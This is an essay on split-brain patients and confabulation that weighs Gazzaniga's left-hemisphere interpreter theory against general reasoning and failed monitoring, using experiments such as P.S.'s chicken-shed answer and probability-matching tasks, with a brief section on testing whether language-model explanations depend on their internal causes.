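# Split-Brain Patients, Confabulation and the Case for a Separate Explanatory System

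## What would show that explaining is separate from doing?

Split-brain patients are people whose corpus callosum was cut to treat epilepsy. It is the main bundle of fibres joining the two halves of the brain. In the 1970s, experimenters showed one of these patients, known as P.S., a snow scene that reached only the half of his brain that does not control speech. The half that controls speech received only a picture of a chicken claw. The snow scene led him to pick out a picture of a snow shovel with his left hand. When the experimenters asked why he chose it, he answered at once that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

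The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga, one of the split-brain experimenters, concludes from such cases in *Michael S. Gazzaniga*, an account of his career, that the brain has a system for explaining, distinct from the systems that act. People with other kinds of brain damage also give fluent, confident and false accounts of themselves. Some deny that a paralysed arm is paralysed, and some who have lost most of their memory describe events that never happened. A single explaining system might produce all these accounts, but whether the evidence supports that depends on what "separate" has to mean.

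### The divided brain

The cortex, the brain's outer layer, has a left and a right hemisphere, and in most people the left one controls speech. Each hemisphere receives visual information from the opposite side of the point where a person is looking, whichever eye it enters by. Each also receives touch mainly from the opposite hand and controls that hand's fine movements. In an intact brain, this division has little effect because the corpus callosum carries information between the hemispheres.

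After the operation, it matters which hemisphere receives a picture, at least in the laboratory. An experimenter asks the patient to stare at a dot and flashes a picture to one side of it, too briefly for the eyes to move there, so that only one hemisphere receives the picture. Gazzaniga first did this in the early 1960s, as a graduate student of the neurobiologist Roger Sperry, with a patient known as W.J. Before surgery, W.J. could name things that appeared on either side or that he held in either hand. Afterward, he still had no trouble naming what reached his left hemisphere. *Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020), a review by researchers who disagree about much of the evidence, describes the classic result, in which a patient speaks as if unaware that anything appeared on his left, yet picks out the matching object with his left hand.

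Outside such tests the patients behave much as they did before surgery, partly because moving their eyes freely lets both hemispheres see the same things. The division is also less clean than the classic result suggests. De Haan and colleagues report that each hemisphere has some control over both upper arms, though not over both sets of fingers, and that patients can say whether and where something appeared anywhere in the visual field. Surgeons also cut more fibres in some patients than in others. It is therefore safer to claim that the speaking hemisphere had no information about what a hidden picture showed than to claim that it had no information that a picture had appeared.

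### What counts as confabulation

Clinicians call false accounts like these confabulation, a term they have used in a narrow and a broad sense. The narrow sense covers false memories. *Confabulating, Misremembering, Relearning* quotes an early definition by Berlyne, which describes confabulation as a falsification of memory in a fully conscious person with dementia from a brain disease. *Stranger than Fiction* (Bortolotti, 2017) describes Henry, whose memory is poor after damage to the frontal part of his brain. He correctly reports that he is married with four children, but says he has been married for four months, when the true figure is thirty years. Asked how he could already have four children, he replies, falsely, that they are adopted. Clinicians call the "four months" claim a primary confabulation and the adoption story a secondary one, which Henry produces to defend the first claim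 against a challenge. The adoption story is more like what P.S. said, since both men were using the information they had to make sense of an awkward fact.

The philosopher William Hirstein defines confabulation broadly, as any ill-grounded claim that a person makes in good faith, without realising that it is ill-grounded. His definition covers memory loss, denial of paralysis and split-brain patients. According to a review of his book *Brain Fiction*, what these people have in common is that they do not know something and do not know that they do not know it.

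On either definition, a confabulator differs from a liar in offering his story as a faithful report. A liar believes his story is untrue, or knows he has no basis for it, and tells it anyway. Both might say exactly the same sentence, so telling them apart requires evidence about what the speaker believes and intends.

Bortolotti thinks a confabulation need not be false, because a person with no access to the relevant evidence can still hit on the truth by accident. In *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation*, Bernecker (2017) describes a hypochondriac who "remembers" having had thyroid cancer on almost no evidence, and who did in fact have it, though no doctor ever found it. Most recorded confabulations are false as well as ill-grounded, so a working definition can be limited to false statements made without intent to deceive, by someone who does not notice that they lack the knowledge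 to make them. But the accidentally true ones show that checking whether an explanation is true is a poor way to find out where it came from.

### A test for disconnection

Bernecker applies that lesson to memory. On his view, causal history determines whether something is a confabulation. A genuine memory depends on an earlier experience or belief, so if the earlier state had been different, the memory would have been too. A confabulation lacks this dependence.

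The same idea gives a test for explanations of actions. Call the action A, and let K be one of its causes. Let C be the visible context, meaning everything else that the person giving the explanation can observe, such as the cards on the table, the wording of the question and the experimenter's face. Let E be the explanation. Then:

*An explainer is disconnected from K if, with A and C held fixed, changing K leaves E unchanged.*

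In symbols, E(A, C, K) = E(A, C, K′) for any two causes K and K′ that would each have produced A. People don't word an explanation the same way every time, so an experimenter would run many trials and check whether each kind of explanation comes up equally often under K and K′.

In a hypothetical experiment, a split-brain patient sits in front of several cards, one of which shows an umbrella. On every trial, his left hemisphere receives a picture of a boot. His right hemisphere receives a picture of a rainy street on half the trials and a sunny beach on the other half, and either picture prompts his left hand to pick the umbrella. The experimenter then asks why he picked it.

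Suppose a split-brain patient chooses an umbrella on every trial. The hidden picture is a rainy street on half the trials and a sunny beach on the other half, while the visible context stays the same. If he talks about rain after the street and sunshine after the beach, some route connects his explanation to the hidden picture. If he always says that an umbrella keeps your boots dry, his explanation doesn't depend on the picture. The same is true if he always says "because it was raining", even though he is right half the time. An experimenter who had used only the rainy street would have thought he was reporting his real reason.

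The test can also show disconnection without confabulation. A patient who says "I don't know" on every trial is disconnected from the picture but has not confabulated. A patient who cannot name either picture but mentions something gloomy after the street and something cheerful after the beach has given a poor account that still depends on the cause. That would be a partial connection, perhaps through mood.

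The action must stay the same when the hidden picture changes. If the hand picked an umbrella after a picture of a rainy street and a shovel after a picture of a snowdrift, the patient's explanation would change too, but he could change it just by watching his own hand.

By this standard, P.S.'s answer is only suggestive, because it came from one trial with one hidden picture. To conclude that he would have said the same thing if a different picture had led him to the shovel, we have to assume, based on the anatomy, that no information about the snow scene crossed to the side of the brain that controls speech.

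An unchanging explanation can also mislead. Bortolotti points out that "why did you choose this?" can be a request for the cause of a choice or for good reasons in its favour. A patient who takes it as a request for good reasons might praise umbrellas on every trial while knowing what had prompted his choice. A liar could produce the same pattern. The question therefore has to be clearly about causes, and the person has to be trying to answer it truthfully.

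Even a clean result would establish less than Gazzaniga wants. A stranger who watched the session and saw the cards, the boot and the moving hand, but not the hidden pictures, would also give the same explanation on both kinds of trial. People who explain somebody else's behaviour are ordinarily disconnected from its cause, and that doesn't require a special part of the brain.

### Three rival claims

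So a disconnected explanation leaves open what produced it. There are at least three candidates, and they differ in what else they predict.

Gazzaniga proposes that the brain has a system dedicated to explaining. On his account, the brain consists of many subsystems, each of which can process information outside awareness and produce behaviour, moods and thoughts. A "special system" in the left hemisphere, which he named the interpreter, monitors what the others do and fits it into a story. If he is right, the interpreter should have a location, and damage to it should impair people's accounts of themselves more than their reasoning about other things.

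A simpler claim is that patients use general reasoning to fill gaps in their information. People work out why a car will not start or why a neighbour is in a bad mood by picking the most plausible cause of what they observe, and they may explain their own behaviour the same way when they don't have access to its real cause. According to Bortolotti, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Tim Wilson interpreted the mistaken reasons that healthy shoppers give for their choices in this way. If this claim is right, patients' explanations should resemble those of a well-placed onlooker and improve as soon as the patients get the missing information.

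The remaining possibility is that monitoring, the checking that normally stops a false belief or memory from being accepted or spoken, has failed. Everyone comes up with wrong guesses and muddled memories but usually discards them. On this view, brain damage weakens that check and need not create a new source of false statements, so the errors should extend well beyond explanations of one's own actions to dates, places and past events. Henry fits this fairly well, since he maintained that he had been married for four months despite having four children. Split-brain patients are harder to place. Gazzaniga reports that they always understand something of their surgery, yet never explain a choice by saying that the information went to the side of the brain that cannot speak. That could be a lapse in checking, but they could equally be doing what most people do when casually asked for their reasons,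 which is to answer without first considering their medical history.

The claims can overlap. Gap-filling would explain where a false account comes from, and failed monitoring would explain why the person does not withdraw it, so a single patient might show both. Different conditions may also need different explanations. Bortolotti and Cox argue in *'Faultless' ignorance* that no single theory explains what causes confabulation, and that the impairments behind it probably have different bases in the brain. The main conflict is between a dedicated system and general reasoning, because if general reasoning accounts for everything patients say, there is no need to posit a separate interpreter.

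### What a dissociation licenses

Neuropsychologists commonly argue that two abilities are separate by looking at what brain damage takes away and what it leaves. In a single dissociation, damage ruins ability A and spares ability B. This shows that B can work without whatever the damage destroyed, but both abilities may still depend on the same brain system if A is just more demanding. For example, someone who can add after a stroke but can no longer do long division may have one weakened ability for arithmetic.

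A double dissociation is a pair of cases in which one patient has lost ability A but kept B, and the reverse is true of the other. A difference in difficulty can't explain this pattern, because if A were merely the harder task, nobody should lose B and keep A. In the textbook example, from the nineteenth century, Paul Broca described patients who could barely speak but understood speech, while Carl Wernicke described patients who spoke fluently but incoherently and understood little. Such a pair is good evidence that the two abilities depend on at least partly different processes, though it may not prove that the mind has separate modules.

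A double dissociation between explaining one's own behaviour and reasoning in general would support Gazzaniga's claim that the brain has a separate interpreter. One patient would reason normally about machines, stories and other people but be unable to explain her own actions, even with all the relevant information. Another would reason badly about everything else but still explain his own actions accurately. A double dissociation between explaining and doing is easy to find and would not show that there is an interpreter. For example, a person who has lost the power of speech may still be able to make tea, and a person with two paralysed hands can explain why he would like some.

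Split-brain surgery cuts a path between the ability to choose and the ability to explain but leaves both more or less intact, so it doesn't produce a patient who has lost one and kept the other. P.S. could still choose a sensible card and give a sensible-sounding reason, but he lacked the information that should have linked the two. His remark about the chicken shed is just what one would expect from an interpreter, but also from ordinary reasoning based only on the claw and the shovel. Other kinds of evidence are needed to tell whether a separate interpreter exists.

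### Answers and explanations in a language model

A language model is a program that continues text, and people can ask it for its reasons much as the experimenters asked P.S. for his. It writes one token, a word or piece of a word, at a time. To produce each token it runs a forward pass, in which it turns all the text so far into lists of numbers and puts them through a long series of layers. Each layer computes new numbers, called activations, from the previous ones, and the pass ends with a probability for every token that could come next. The program then picks a token, adds it to the text and runs another pass. A one-word answer may take a single pass. If the user then asks for the reason, the model writes its explanation in later passes, with its own answer now part of the text. In the usual design these later passes can draw on the activations computed for earlier tokens, so the explanation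 could use information from the process behind the answer, whether or not it does. To apply the test for disconnection here, K would be some feature of the activations that led to the answer, and the visible context would be the text. In a given model the text determines the activations, so a researcher cannot vary K simply by asking the same question again. She has to alter the activations directly, or alter the model.

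## What did split-brain patients say when asked about actions they had not started?

In a split-brain experiment, the experimenter knows why the patient's left hand moved because she prompted the movement. In ordinary life, there is usually no separate record of the real cause to check a person's explanation against, such as when a shopper explains why she bought a coat.

### The card test

In *A Divided Mind*, LeDoux, Wilson and Gazzaniga (1977) had P.S. sit about a metre from an opaque screen and stare at a dot in its centre. A slide projector with an electronic shutter then showed a word to the left or right of the dot for 100 to 150 milliseconds, so that only the opposite hemisphere received it.

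In the card test, the experimenters flashed two pictures, one on each side of the dot. The patient then pointed to the picture cards, from a set in full view, that went with what he had seen. He could give a separate answer with each hand. The experimenter then asked why he had chosen those cards.

On the famous trial, the chicken claw appeared to the right of the dot and the snow scene to the left. P.S. pointed to a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left, so both hands made the correct match. Gazzaniga gives his full answer in his autobiography. P.S. began, "Oh, that's simple," then explained that the claw went with the chicken "and you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed."

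The first half of that answer is true. P.S. could report seeing the claw, and he picked the chicken because of it. He then explained the shovel as part of the same farmyard scene.

Gazzaniga has told the story in different ways. In his autobiography, the question covers both cards. In *The Split Brain Revisited* (Scientific American, 1998), the experimenters ask only why the left hand is pointing to its card, and he paraphrases the reply so that the patient claims the right hemisphere chose the shovel to clean out a chicken shed. In a caption to the same picture on a Planetary Society website, he uses nearly the same wording as in the autobiography but leaves out "that's simple."

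These differences change what P.S. appears to have claimed. "You need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed" is a good reason for pairing a shovel with a chicken, but P.S. did not quite say that this was why he pointed to the shovel. The magazine paraphrase has him say so. It also has him name his right hemisphere as the chooser, which is hard to reconcile with Gazzaniga's report that patients never cite their surgery to explain their choices. The paraphrase is probably just inexact. But if the experimenter did ask about both cards, "that's simple" may have referred mostly to the chicken, and we know less about how sure P.S. was of the shovel than the retellings suggest.

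### Commands to the silent hemisphere

In a second kind of trial, the experimenters flashed a written command to the left of the dot and, once the patient had obeyed it, asked him aloud why he had acted. LeDoux, Michel and Lau (2020), in *A little history goes a long way*, recall that P.S. got up after the command "stand up" and explained, "Oh, I needed to stretch." Gazzaniga describes a patient who laughed after the command "laugh." "You guys come up and test us every month," the patient said. "What a way to make a living!" After "walk," a patient would get up and start to leave the testing van, and might say he was going into the house for a Coke.

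These trials are more informative than the card test in one respect. P.S. had a real reason for picking the chicken and only had to extend it to explain the shovel. A patient who suddenly finds himself standing up has no true explanation to extend, so he has to build one from what he can observe or feel, such as stiff legs, odd visitors or a house nearby. A bystander might have guessed the same answers.

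### Why P.S. was unusual

The command trials need a patient whose right hemisphere can read but cannot speak, and few patients fit that description. One was P.S., a right-handed boy who had severe convulsions at about age two that began in the left temporal region of his brain. The seizures came back when he was ten and no treatment controlled them, so in January 1976 surgeons cut his whole corpus callosum. LeDoux and colleagues found that his right hemisphere handled language better than that of any split-brain patient before him. He could not talk about words that reached it, but he could answer questions about them by arranging Scrabble letters, mostly with his left hand.

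For example, the experimenter would say "Who blank?" and flash the missing words, "are you," to the left of the dot. P.S. spelled "Paul," his name. He also spelled "car" for his favourite hobby and "automobile race" for the job he would pick. When the experimenters asked his left hemisphere about work, he said, "Oh, be a draftsman, I guess." He could not name the flashed words on any of the spelling trials.

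This makes it hard to dismiss the left hand's choices as reflexes or lucky guesses. His right hemisphere could take in a question and produce a relevant answer that he could not put into speech, so there was probably a real reason for choosing the shovel that his spoken account missed.

P.S. is a poor guide to everyone else. LeDoux and colleagues warn that he shows what a right hemisphere can do, and that most may not do it. In Scientific American, Gazzaniga goes further and concludes that most people's right hemispheres cannot handle even rudimentary language. Early seizures in P.S.'s left hemisphere may have shifted some of his language to the right, though nobody can check that now. In their 2020 history, LeDoux and colleagues still leave open whether his kind of divided mind is typical or the result of reorganisation after disease.

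Some patients' abilities also changed over time. *Emergence of Left Visual Field Naming* describes two patients, from a group in the eastern United States, who could respond aloud to things on their left. J.W. began to speak from his right hemisphere 13 years after surgery. V.P. could at first obey the written command "smile" but would make up a reason when asked why she was smiling. Two years later, she could state the real reason, because her right hemisphere had gained the ability to speak. The command trials therefore required particular patients at a particular stage. The card test needs no reading, so in principle many more patients could have taken it.

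### How many patients, and how often?

Gazzaniga identifies only three patients, P.S., V.P. and J.W., as giving made-up reasons. The chicken-shed answer comes from one trial with P.S. Gazzaniga presents the claw and the snow scene as an example of the card test, which implies that the experimenters used other pairs of pictures, but he does not report any other answers from P.S. or the number of trials. He writes that a "few" patients had language in both hemispheres, and he does not identify the one who laughed. He writes that a patient "might say" they were going to get a coke, so that answer may be a composite.

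LeDoux and colleagues come closest to giving a frequency, recalling that P.S. "routinely" told a story that made sense of what he had done. This is some evidence, since it comes from a researcher who was there. But without a count, "routinely" could mean nearly every trial or most of the trials that people later thought worth retelling.

The same researchers did keep systematic records of other things. In the 1977 paper, LeDoux and colleagues printed P.S.'s ratings of sixteen words on a seven-point scale from good to bad, with each word presented to one hemisphere at a time. His right hemisphere consistently gave the more negative ratings. About a month later he rated sixteen words with personal meaning for him on a five-point scale, and the two hemispheres agreed on twelve. The evidence that the hemispheres could have different preferences is therefore quantitative, but the paper contains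 no "why did you do that?" trials, and the answers to that question are known mainly from anecdotes.

Retelling can also make an answer neater. In the 1977 paper, P.S. spelled "automobile race" as his choice of job. In the 2020 history, which has the same first author, he spelled "race car driver." That change is harmless, but a small change in wording matters more in the chicken-shed answer, whose best-known versions also date from twenty years or more after the trial.

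### Was the explanation disconnected from the cause?

To apply the test for disconnection to P.S., the experimenters would have needed a second hidden picture that also led him to choose the shovel with his left hand, such as one of a heap of coal. Gazzaniga and LeDoux describe no such comparison.

A true answer would have proved little, because the card showed a *snow* shovel and P.S. could have said "it's for clearing snow" just from looking at it. His actual answer is more informative. He passed over the obvious use and gave one that suited the claw, which suggests that he drew on what had reached his left hemisphere. A good way to check would be to replace the claw with another picture. If a horseshoe on the right had led him to talk about cleaning out a stable, his explanation would clearly have depended on the picture on the right.

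The command trials are harder to test in this way, because a different command usually produces a different action. An experimenter might be able to use the word "laugh" and a funny cartoon, and compare the reasons the patient gave if both made him laugh.

The case of J.W. shows that a hidden cause can affect a patient's action without informing his explanation of it. The experimenters flashed "pink" to his right hemisphere and "bottle" to his left, then showed him pictures of at least ten bottles and told him to use only his right hand. Gazzaniga did not expect J.W. to be able to use the word "pink", but he pointed straight to the pink bottle. The word had evidently influenced the hand that his left hemisphere normally controls. When the experimenters asked why he had chosen that bottle, J.W. said, "Pink is a nice color." The answer mentions the right feature, but he could have come up with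 it just by looking at the bottle.

V.P. is the patient most likely to have had a partial connection between her hemispheres. When her right hemisphere still could not speak, Gazzaniga showed it a film in which a man pushes another off a balcony and throws a fire bomb on him. A device tracked her eyes and shut off the projector if she tried to look toward the picture. Afterward, she said she didn't really know what she had seen, perhaps just a white flash, and then suggested red trees, "like in the fall." She said maybe she didn't like the room, or maybe Gazzaniga was making her nervous. Then she told an assistant that she liked him but was "scared of him for some reason."

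Gazzaniga thinks the fear spread to the speaking hemisphere but the film's content did not, so V.P. attributed the fear to whatever was around her. If that is right, she correctly reported feeling afraid but guessed wrongly at the cause. The red trees may mean that a trace of the fire also reached that hemisphere. Her responses to a calm film, or to a frightening film without fire, would help show whether it did, but Gazzaniga reports neither.

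### What "I don't know" would have meant

Split-brain patients sometimes admitted ignorance. In the classic tests they said they had seen nothing on the left, and V.P. could not say what the film had shown. Gazzaniga and Gail Risse got a similar answer from patients whose left hemisphere had been anaesthetised. They put an object in the patient's left hand during the anaesthesia and asked what it had been after the anaesthetic wore off. The patients said they had no idea, but then easily pointed to a matching object with the left hand.

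All of those were answers to "what did you see?" or "what did you hold?". A patient who has no memory of a picture has an obvious reason to say so. But a patient asked "why did you do that?" has just watched his own hand act and can always think of a sensible motive for it.

If P.S. had answered "I don't know," he would have recognized that he didn't know why he had acted, without making up a reason, which would suggest that his monitoring was working. If he had regularly answered this way, Gazzaniga would have had little evidence for a system that is always producing explanations.

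In the cases that Gazzaniga and LeDoux recount, no patient answers "why did you do that?" with "I don't know, my hand did that by itself." V.P.'s "for some reason" comes closest, but she was talking about a feeling. The way the experimenters ran the card test may have made such answers less likely. Gazzaniga explains that patients sometimes have trouble controlling the left arm and then tend to dismiss whatever it does. He considers the card test inappropriate on such occasions, and the experimenters switched to showing one set of pictures and allowing only the right hand. J.W. picked his pink bottle on one of those days. Gazzaniga does not mention how common they were, but they are the days when a patient might have said that the hand acted by itself. The rule was reasonable, since patients cannot reliably point at cards with an arm they cannot control, but it means that the card test mostly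 sampled patients who were ready to treat the left hand's choices as their own.

### The first theory of the interpreter

Gazzaniga and LeDoux set out their early theory in a 1978 book, *The Integrated Mind*, which includes their chapter *On the Mechanisms of Mind*. Its references include psychologist Leon Festinger's 1957 book on cognitive dissonance, the stress people feel when events do not match their expectations. Gazzaniga and Festinger were friends and had lunch together every week in New York for years.

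In LeDoux and colleagues' summary of the theory, P.S. became aware that his body had done something he had not initiated. This caused dissonance, which he relieved by making up a reason. They also describe a broader proposal that people use such narratives to keep a sense of being one mind while many brain systems work in parallel. Gazzaniga cites his 1985 book for the name "interpreter," so the main idea came some years before the label.

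The dissonance account conflicts with Gazzaniga's report that patients tend to see their actions in these tests as coming from their own will, even when the right hemisphere is responsible. If P.S. felt that he had chosen the shovel himself, there was no mismatch to relieve. Nothing in the published exchanges shows that his brain detected and resolved a mismatch before he became aware of it, though that is possible. The experimenter's request for a reason is a simpler trigger for his explanation, since P.S. could see a shovel under his finger and knew about the claw.

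## Does the left hemisphere contain a specialised interpreter?

Split-brain patients' made-up reasons came from the left hemisphere, but perhaps only because it was the one that could answer the experimenters aloud. Gazzaniga makes a stronger claim. *Brain activations associated with probability matching* (Miller, Valsangkar-Smyth and colleagues, 2005) cites his 2000 review in *Brain* for the view that the left hemisphere has a "unique capacity and drive to interpret the world". On that view, the patient who said the shovel was for the chicken shed was interpreting his own behaviour in the way his left hemisphere interprets everything else.

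Experimenters can test this idea without asking patients to explain themselves. If the left hemisphere habitually goes beyond the evidence, it should do so when a patient tries to recognise pictures, guess random events or infer causes. But positive results would weaken Gazzaniga's case that the interpreter is specialised. The more it does besides explaining the patient's own actions, the harder it is to distinguish from general reasoning that happens to depend on the left hemisphere.

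*Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies* (Marinsek, Turner and colleagues, 2014), a review that Gazzaniga co-wrote, points out that cortical space is limited, so it would be wasteful for both hemispheres to do the same job. This is a plausible reason why an ability might sit on one side, but it applies to any ability and gives no special reason to expect a system for explaining.

### Remembering scenes that never appeared

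In 1992, Elizabeth Phelps and Gazzaniga showed split-brain patients scenes with a common theme and later tested each hemisphere's memory for them, mixing in some new scenes. According to Marinsek and colleagues, patients remembered accurately when tested through the right hemisphere, but when tested through the left they claimed to recognise new scenes that fit the theme. After seeing a man wake up and get dressed, for example, a patient might "recognise" a scene of him brushing his teeth.

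These mistakes resemble the chicken-shed answer, since the patient fills a gap with something plausible and does not notice. A habit of saying "yes" would not explain them very well, because the new scenes that patients mistook for old ones fit the story.

Still, this difference between the hemispheres may not depend on stories. *Right-Hemisphere Memory Superiority*, a 1995 paper, describes six experiments with one patient whose corpus callosum had been completely cut. His right hemisphere was better than his left at rejecting new items that resembled ones he had seen. This held for faces, lists of words from the same category, and abstract visual forms. A list of fruits can suggest a missing fruit much as a story can suggest a missing scene, but an abstract shape suggests no story. At least part of the right hemisphere's advantage may therefore come from keeping a more literal record of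 what the patient saw.

The paper links the left hemisphere's confusions to its other abilities, such as imagination, mental manipulation and complex language. Someone who imagines related things while looking at a picture may later mistake what they imagined for what they saw. This explains false recognition well, but the errors would then be a side effect of thinking about the material rather than of a drive to explain it.

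The left hemisphere's inaccuracy also depends on the material. Long, Johns and Jonathan (2012) tested healthy people's memory for short passages and found that both hemispheres kept accurate information about the concepts in them, though they organised it differently. The false-recognition results are evidence that the two hemispheres remember differently, but they provide little evidence about how people arrive at reasons.

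### Guessing the next event

In 2000, George Wolford, Michael Miller and Gazzaniga moved from studying memory to studying prediction. In their task, the patient repeatedly guesses which of two events will happen next. The order is random, but one event happens more often than the other.

Suppose that a light appears at the top of a screen on 75% of trials and at the bottom on 25%. A person who matches these frequencies guesses "top" on 75% of trials, spread at random. Out of 100 trials, he makes 75 "top" guesses, of which about 56 are right, and 25 "bottom" guesses, of which about 6 are right. His expected score is:

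0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.625, or 62.5%.

A person who says "top" every time scores 75%. Psychologists call this strategy maximising. If the more common event has probability *p*, matching scores *p*² + (1 − *p*)² and maximising scores *p*. The difference is (1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1), which is positive when *p* is between a half and one, so matching always scores lower. Most people use it anyway.

Wolford and his colleagues tested two split-brain patients. The patients matched when the task was presented to the left hemisphere, but maximised, and so scored higher, when it was presented to the right.

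The experimenters read the left hemisphere's worse strategy as a sign that it was searching for a pattern. If the lights did follow a rule, such as repeating top, top, top, bottom, a person who found it could score 100%, while a maximiser would be stuck at 75%. Any correct rule would have to include "bottom" a quarter of the time. Someone who keeps trying out possible rules will therefore match, guessing "bottom" on about a quarter of trials, even if the sequence is random and every rule he tries is wrong. People who do these tasks often report patterns that aren't there, and those reports tend to go along with matching.

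But other habits produce the same numbers. Someone who always guesses whatever happened on the previous trial will also say "top" 75% of the time and score 62.5% on a random sequence, without any theory about the lights. An experimenter could hide a real pattern in the sequence to distinguish this person from someone who looks for rules. If the lights kept repeating top, top, top, bottom, the person who copies the previous trial would get only half the guesses right, while the person who looks for rules should eventually get nearly all of them right.

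Maximising doesn't show that an interpreter is missing either. Miller and colleagues gave a similar task to 22 healthy people, with the more common event on 70% of trials. Eighteen matched, choosing that event between 56% and 82% of the time. The other four maximised, choosing it on more than 90% of trials. One of them told the experimenter he knew he would be right most often if he always picked "top", so he evidently had a theory about the sequence, and a better one than the matchers had.

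The same experiment did not find the pattern-seeker in the left hemisphere. Miller and colleagues scanned people's brains during the task with functional MRI, which tracks activity through changes in blood oxygen. They expected mostly left-hemisphere activity in the people who matched, but the strongest activity was in right frontal and parietal areas.

They suggest that looking for a pattern requires people to keep recent trials in mind, and that this kind of spatial memory relies mostly on the right hemisphere. To test this, they compared guessing with a task in which people had to report where a shape had appeared three trials earlier. Guessing no longer produced noticeably more activity in the right frontal and parietal areas. This removes the direct contradiction with the split-brain result, but there is still no visible left-hemisphere process for finding patterns in the healthy brain.

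The evidence for the appeal to memory is also shaky. In 2004, Wolford, Miller and others reported that people who did the three-trials-back task while guessing switched from matching to maximising, as if they no longer had the capacity to look for patterns. FORRT's *Searching for Patterns in Random Sequences*, an entry in a catalogue of replication attempts, lists a failed replication from 2019. The researchers found no reliable effect of mental load on which strategy people chose, and many of their analyses favoured no effect.

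The most damaging result for a purely left-hemisphere interpreter came from repeating the guessing experiment with different pictures. In *Probability matching in the right hemisphere*, Miller and Valsangkar-Smyth (2005) had a split-brain patient guess which of two types of face would come next, and the right hemisphere matched its guesses to how often each type appeared. The right hemisphere is better at processing faces, so perhaps each side searches for patterns in the material it handles well, though one patient isn't enough to establish this. But either this patient had an interpreter on the right as well, or matching isn't evidence of an interpreter and the original experiment is much weaker support for one on the left.

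### Working out a cause

A 1984 experiment by Gazzaniga and Charlotte Smylie came closer to testing explanation. They showed pairs of objects to one hemisphere of split-brain patients, then asked the patients to point to a picture of the result of combining the two. For a match and a wooden log, for example, the choices were a bonfire, a woodpile and a lit cigarette.

Each wrong answer was associated with one of the objects, the woodpile with the log and the lit cigarette with the match. A patient who picked by association could easily choose either. Only the bonfire required working out what the match would do to the log. Marinsek and colleagues report that only the left hemisphere could do this, with either pictures or words, although both hemispheres had large vocabularies.

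This experiment supports Gazzaniga better than the others do. The right hemisphere recognised the objects but could not link them as cause and effect, which an explanation requires. A patient who could not make that link would be unable to say why a hand had moved, even if he knew everything that had happened beforehand.

People can also have the impression of seeing a cause directly, as when one billiard ball rolls into another and the second rolls away. Finding which of two switches controls a lamp, by contrast, takes several tries and some reasoning. In 2005, Matthew Roser and colleagues reported that split-brain patients' hemispheres differ in these two abilities. According to Marinsek and colleagues' summary, only the left hemisphere could use evidence to work out an underlying causal structure, while the right was skilled at judging causes from perception.

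Brain scans of healthy people fit this reasonably well. According to *Neural correlates of causal power judgments*, watching one object appear to launch another raises activity in right frontal and parietal areas. Judging whether two words are related as cause and effect activates the left dorsolateral prefrontal cortex more than judging whether they are merely associated. But it also activates part of the right parietal lobe more, so the division between the hemispheres isn't complete.

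Roser's result helps address the worry that the right hemisphere in the 1984 experiment may just be worse at hard tasks. If that were the only difference, the right hemisphere should be no better than the left at judging any kind of cause. A right-hemisphere advantage for visible causes and a left-hemisphere advantage for inferred ones would be a double dissociation, but only between two ways of judging causes in general. The tasks with the log, the lamp and the billiard balls don't test the patient's knowledge of himself.

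### The side that can talk

The left hemisphere may look like the interpreter because it is the side that speaks. Myers (1984) objected that people who use language to judge intelligence will always underestimate a hemisphere that cannot talk. The right hemisphere of P.S., the patient who saw the snow scene, might have had a good explanation for the shovel, or a far-fetched one for what his right hand was doing, but the experimenters would have heard neither.

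Gazzaniga notes that the causal-inference task needed no speech, which is a good reply to the claim that the right hemisphere knows the cause but can't say it. Patients pointed with the hand that the tested hemisphere controls, and the right hemisphere still failed. Its vocabulary also makes it hard to argue that it didn't know the words.

Yet language may matter for thinking as well as for speaking. A person may work out that a match and a log make a fire partly by putting it into words, and a hemisphere with many nouns but little grammar would be at a disadvantage even if the patient could answer by pointing. The patient also has to understand what "combine these" means, which a large vocabulary doesn't guarantee.

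A better test would reverse the roles in the card experiment. The experimenter would prompt an action through the left hemisphere, hide the cause from the right, and ask the right hemisphere for a reason. P.S. could have answered by spelling with his left hand, as he did when asked about his favourite hobby. Other patients could point to one of several pictured reasons. If the right hemisphere chose a plausible but false reason as readily as the left does, the interpreter would not be specific to the left hemisphere. If it chose "don't know", Gazzaniga's claim would be much stronger. In all the trials that he and LeDoux recount, the experimenters questioned the speaking hemisphere.

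### An interpreter for vision

The neuroscientist Paul Corballis accepts that the left hemisphere interprets but argues that the right has its own interpreter, for vision. Seeing requires a lot of guesswork because the image on the retina is flat, and many different arrangements of objects could have produced it. When a book covers part of a plate, people see a whole plate behind it, although the image would also fit a crescent. The brain has filled the gap with the most likely explanation. The right hemisphere's skill with visible causes, for which Marinsek and colleagues cite Corballis among others, would be another example of visual interpretation.

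If he is right, interpreting happens in many parts of the brain, and each hemisphere does more of it for some kinds of material. The patient whose right hemisphere matched frequencies for faces fits this view well.

A defender of Gazzaniga could answer that seeing a whole plate isn't giving a reason, and that nobody can question the visual process about its result. That seems fair, and it preserves a real difference between the two hemispheres. But it also limits what is special about the left hemisphere to interpretation that people can put into words, which brings back the objection about speech.

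### Proposing explanations and rejecting them

Marinsek and colleagues propose a different division of labour, in which the left hemisphere reduces uncertainty by forming hypotheses and the right resolves inconsistency by rejecting those that conflict with the evidence. On this account, a split-brain patient gives a false reason because the right hemisphere can no longer check the left's hypotheses. The account combines Gazzaniga's interpreter with the idea that confabulation comes from failed monitoring, placing the interpreter in the left hemisphere and monitoring in the right.

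Its most striking evidence comes from Deglin and Kinsbourne, who tested people undergoing electroconvulsive therapy, in which doctors use an electric current to trigger a seizure. The treatment can temporarily suppress one hemisphere. Each patient judged the same arguments three times, once before any treatment and once while each hemisphere was suppressed in turn. For one argument, patients were told that every state has a flag and that Zambia is a state, then asked whether Zambia has a flag.

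With the right hemisphere suppressed, patients followed the logic, even when they knew little about the subject or the premises contradicted what they believed. They were also faster and more confident than before treatment. With the left hemisphere suppressed, they relied on what they already knew and often questioned the premises or refused to answer. One patient who had readily concluded that Zambia has a flag now asked how anyone could expect him to know.

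The patients with a working left hemisphere resemble P.S. in their speed and confidence, but they were right. They were asked what followed from the premises, and it followed that there was a flag. They accepted the premises and reasoned from them, whereas P.S. added a chicken shed that nobody had mentioned.

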